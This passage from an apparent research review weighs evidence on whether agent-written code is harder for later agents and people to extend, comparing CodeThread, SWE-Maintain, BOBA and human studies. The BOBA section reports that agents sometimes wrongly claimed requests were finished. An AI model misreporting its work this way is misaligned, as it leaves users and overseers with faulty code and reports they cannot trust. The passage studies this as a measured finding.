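With only one run per starting point, chance makes individual comparisons unreliable. In SWE-Maintain, mini-SWE-agent with DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 43 first changes in one set of runs and 50 in the other, although both sets started from identical code. Many of the differences in CodeThread's 16 comparisons are within that range.

Chance probably doesn't explain the overall result, however. Across every model's tasks, about 292 succeeded only on the developers' code and 162 only on the agent's, while chance alone should give roughly equal numbers. But Patel and colleagues give no interval for the drop, and tasks from the same project aren't independent, which can matter a lot. When Rahman and colleagues treated lines as independent in their study of merged code, 15 of 22 analyses found that people or agents modified Devin's code sooner than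 human code. When they allowed for lines from the same project being related, only three did.

CodeThread drops a task if the agent's rebuilt code already resolves the issue. In these cases the agent wrote better code than the developers, so removing them may make agent code look worse. The paper reports that the filter keeps a large majority of tasks, but the results cover only 704 of the 1,377 tasks for GLM 4.7 and 754 for MiniMax M2.5. It isn't clear how many of the others were dropped because the rebuilt code was wrong and how many because it already resolved the issue. Excluding solved tasks made little difference in SWE-Maintain, where Pan and colleagues found only ten.

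The developers' code in CodeThread has another advantage. Users wrote the issues about that code, and an issue may name a variable or quote a line that the agent's version doesn't contain. The developers also wrote the tests to go with their own fix. Part of the measured disadvantage of agent-written code may therefore come from replacing the original code with any other version, even one by a skilled human developer.

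The loss in CodeThread was about 3 points on SWE-bench Verified, where most fixes are small, and about 6 points on SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Maintain's changes are also small, and half of its projects have fewer than 1,750 lines of Python. When a patch is only 17 lines long, a hard-to-change design has few chances to cause problems.

The agent's earlier code also matters less often in SWE-Maintain than in CodeThread, where the next task directly concerns the code the agent rebuilt. In SWE-Maintain, 55 of the 200 later changes are independent of the earlier ones, and agents would probably do equally well on those 55 no matter who wrote the earlier code.

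SWE-Maintain used newer models than CodeThread, and even in CodeThread, GPT-5 showed no overall loss. Agents also differ in the code they write. Kraishan compared the code that five agents added in pull requests and found significant differences in 44 of 60 pairwise tests of structure. Claude Code typically nested its code four levels deep, compared with three for the other agents and for people. A result for one agent's code may therefore not apply to another's.

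Agent-written code can pass CodeThread's filter despite faults that the tests don't cover. For example, an agent that rebuilds `invoice_total` might add a check that rejects refunds, and the function could still pass the filter and fail only when a later task involves returned goods. CodeThread would count that failure as a drawback of agent code that works, but a project with better tests would have caught the fault before the next task began.

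SWE-Maintain describes a similar case, in which an agent had to make a task-scheduling library run under Python 3. The developers defined file-wide replacements for two outdated names, while the agent corrected only the places its task involved. Both versions passed the tests for this change and the next one. At the third change, other code in the file relied on the definitions missing from the agent's version, and eight of ten tests failed. The paper attributes that code to later commits by the developers, but it also says that episodes leave out the commits between the selected changes, so the case may not represent an ordinary episode.

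Faults, including those that no existing test detects, probably cause most of the measured added difficulty of building on agent-written code. Poor structure may also contribute, though less, particularly in large changes, but neither study shows this clearly.

### An experiment that would decide

A decisive experiment would need several versions of the same earlier change, all passing the same tests, with some written by agents and some by developers who had not seen the original. An agent would then attempt the later task many times on each version. If the new human versions caused the same loss in performance as the agent versions, the original code would have an advantage unrelated to agent authorship.

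Researchers would also have to look for differences in behaviour that the tests miss, as the verifiers in SWE Refactor Bench do. If agents' code still led to more failures after they excluded every version with a known difference, its structure would be the likely cause. Much of the sample should be large tasks and changes to the same functions, where any harm from the code's structure is most likely to appear.

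Cuadron and Gupta (2026), in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, come closest to this design, and they use newer models. Their benchmark contains 280 chains of 20 consecutive requests from 140 Python projects. An agent handles each request in a new conversation and isn't told whether earlier ones succeeded. Cuadron and Gupta also gave agents the same request on three kinds of starting code:

- the developers' code
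- the agent's own code, after it had retried each earlier request until the hidden tests passed
- the agent's own code after a request that it had wrongly reported as finished.

For every model, the success rate on tested agent code was within 4 percentage points of the rate on the developers' code. Requests on faulty agent code failed 9 to 19 percentage points more often than the same requests on the developers' code. These results support SWE-Maintain's main result. They also make patch size a less likely explanation for the disagreement with CodeThread, because the developers' patches average about 400 lines per request.

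But a difference of 4 points matters more when almost every request succeeds. Claude Opus 5 completed 94.8% of requests on the developers' code and 91.2% on its own tested code, so its failure rate rose from 5.2% to 8.8%. For Claude Fable 5 it rose from 4.9% to 7.2%, and for Claude Opus 5.5 only from 3.5% to 4.1%. Agent-written code may therefore still be slightly harder to build on. The experiment also includes only the original human version of the code, and it relies on tests to decide whether an earlier request was correct.

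The paper's best-known comparison, that agents completed 95% of requests taken one at a time but only 51% of whole chains, doesn't measure how much inherited code harms an agent. Even if each request had an independent 95% chance of success, only 0.95^20, or 36%, of 20-request chains would be free of failures. In the benchmark, 39% of attempts had no failed requests or broken tests. The 51% figure is higher because it also includes programs that agents had repaired by the end of the chain.

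Agents were poor at detecting the faults on their own. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether a finished change was correct, the models were right 53% of the time. Telling agents that a request had failed, but not which test, and giving them one chance to repair it raised the average share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. With these repairs, the share of chains containing a regression also rose by 3 to 9 percentage points.

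### When people inherit the code

All three experiments use agents for the later work. Patel and colleagues left out human developers because they would have had to recruit many of them. But *To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* (2026) found that people still do about 83% of the later work on files that agents created. It also found that people and agents changed these files less often than files written by people. The files may have needed less work, but few people may have used them, or developers may have found them hard to understand.

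The best experiment with human participants, *Echoes of AI* (Borg, Hewett and colleagues, 2025), predates the widespread use of coding agents. In late 2024, developers added a feature to a Java web application for finding recipes. Some used AI assistants, mostly GitHub Copilot and ChatGPT, and others worked without them. New participants then each extended a randomly assigned solution from the first group without using AI. Almost all of the 151 participants were professional developers.

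The 75 people who completed the second task took a median of 136 minutes when the earlier code had been written with AI and 173 minutes when it had not. The difference is not statistically significant. Its 95% interval runs from 90 minutes faster with AI-assisted code to 38 minutes slower, so that code could take about a fifth longer to extend. A standard score for code quality was nearly the same in both groups, at 8.49 and 8.44 out of 10.

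The random assignment makes this stronger evidence than a comparison of merged code, but two thirds of the people assigned to the second task did not submit a valid solution. Developers in the first task could also work the way they preferred, so those who used AI may have differed from the others in skill. Those developers could direct the assistant and correct its output, and no participant handed the whole task to an autonomous agent.

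A more recent experiment is about people extending programs they themselves built with an agent. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) asked 54 computer science students to build a variant of tic-tac-toe on a web page. Half had an agent that edited their files. The others had a chatbot that gave only general explanations and snippets of up to five lines, so they had to write or adapt the code themselves. Both tools used GPT-4.1.

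The students then answered 12 questions about their own code and extended the game without the agent. They had to add another way to win, colour the symbols and create a reset button. The students who had used the agent built the first version faster and more accurately, but understood their code much less well. They did only slightly better than the chatbot group on the extension.

Balepur and colleagues explain this as two effects that largely cancel out. The agent left a better program to build on, but the students knew less about it. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse on the extension. That comparison is less reliable than the original randomized one, because the agent affected the accuracy of the first versions. Students who accepted the agent's edits one file at a time understood more than those who let it continue without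 checking, though they already tended to know more about web development.

A developer who wrote a function last month usually remembers why it rejects certain inputs, but won't have that memory if an agent wrote it. This disadvantage doesn't depend on how the code is written. Neither CodeThread nor SWE-Maintain could detect it, because an agent starts every task in a new session and has no memory of the code, whoever wrote it. No published experiment appears to have asked professional developers to extend both code from a current coding agent and comparable code from other people.
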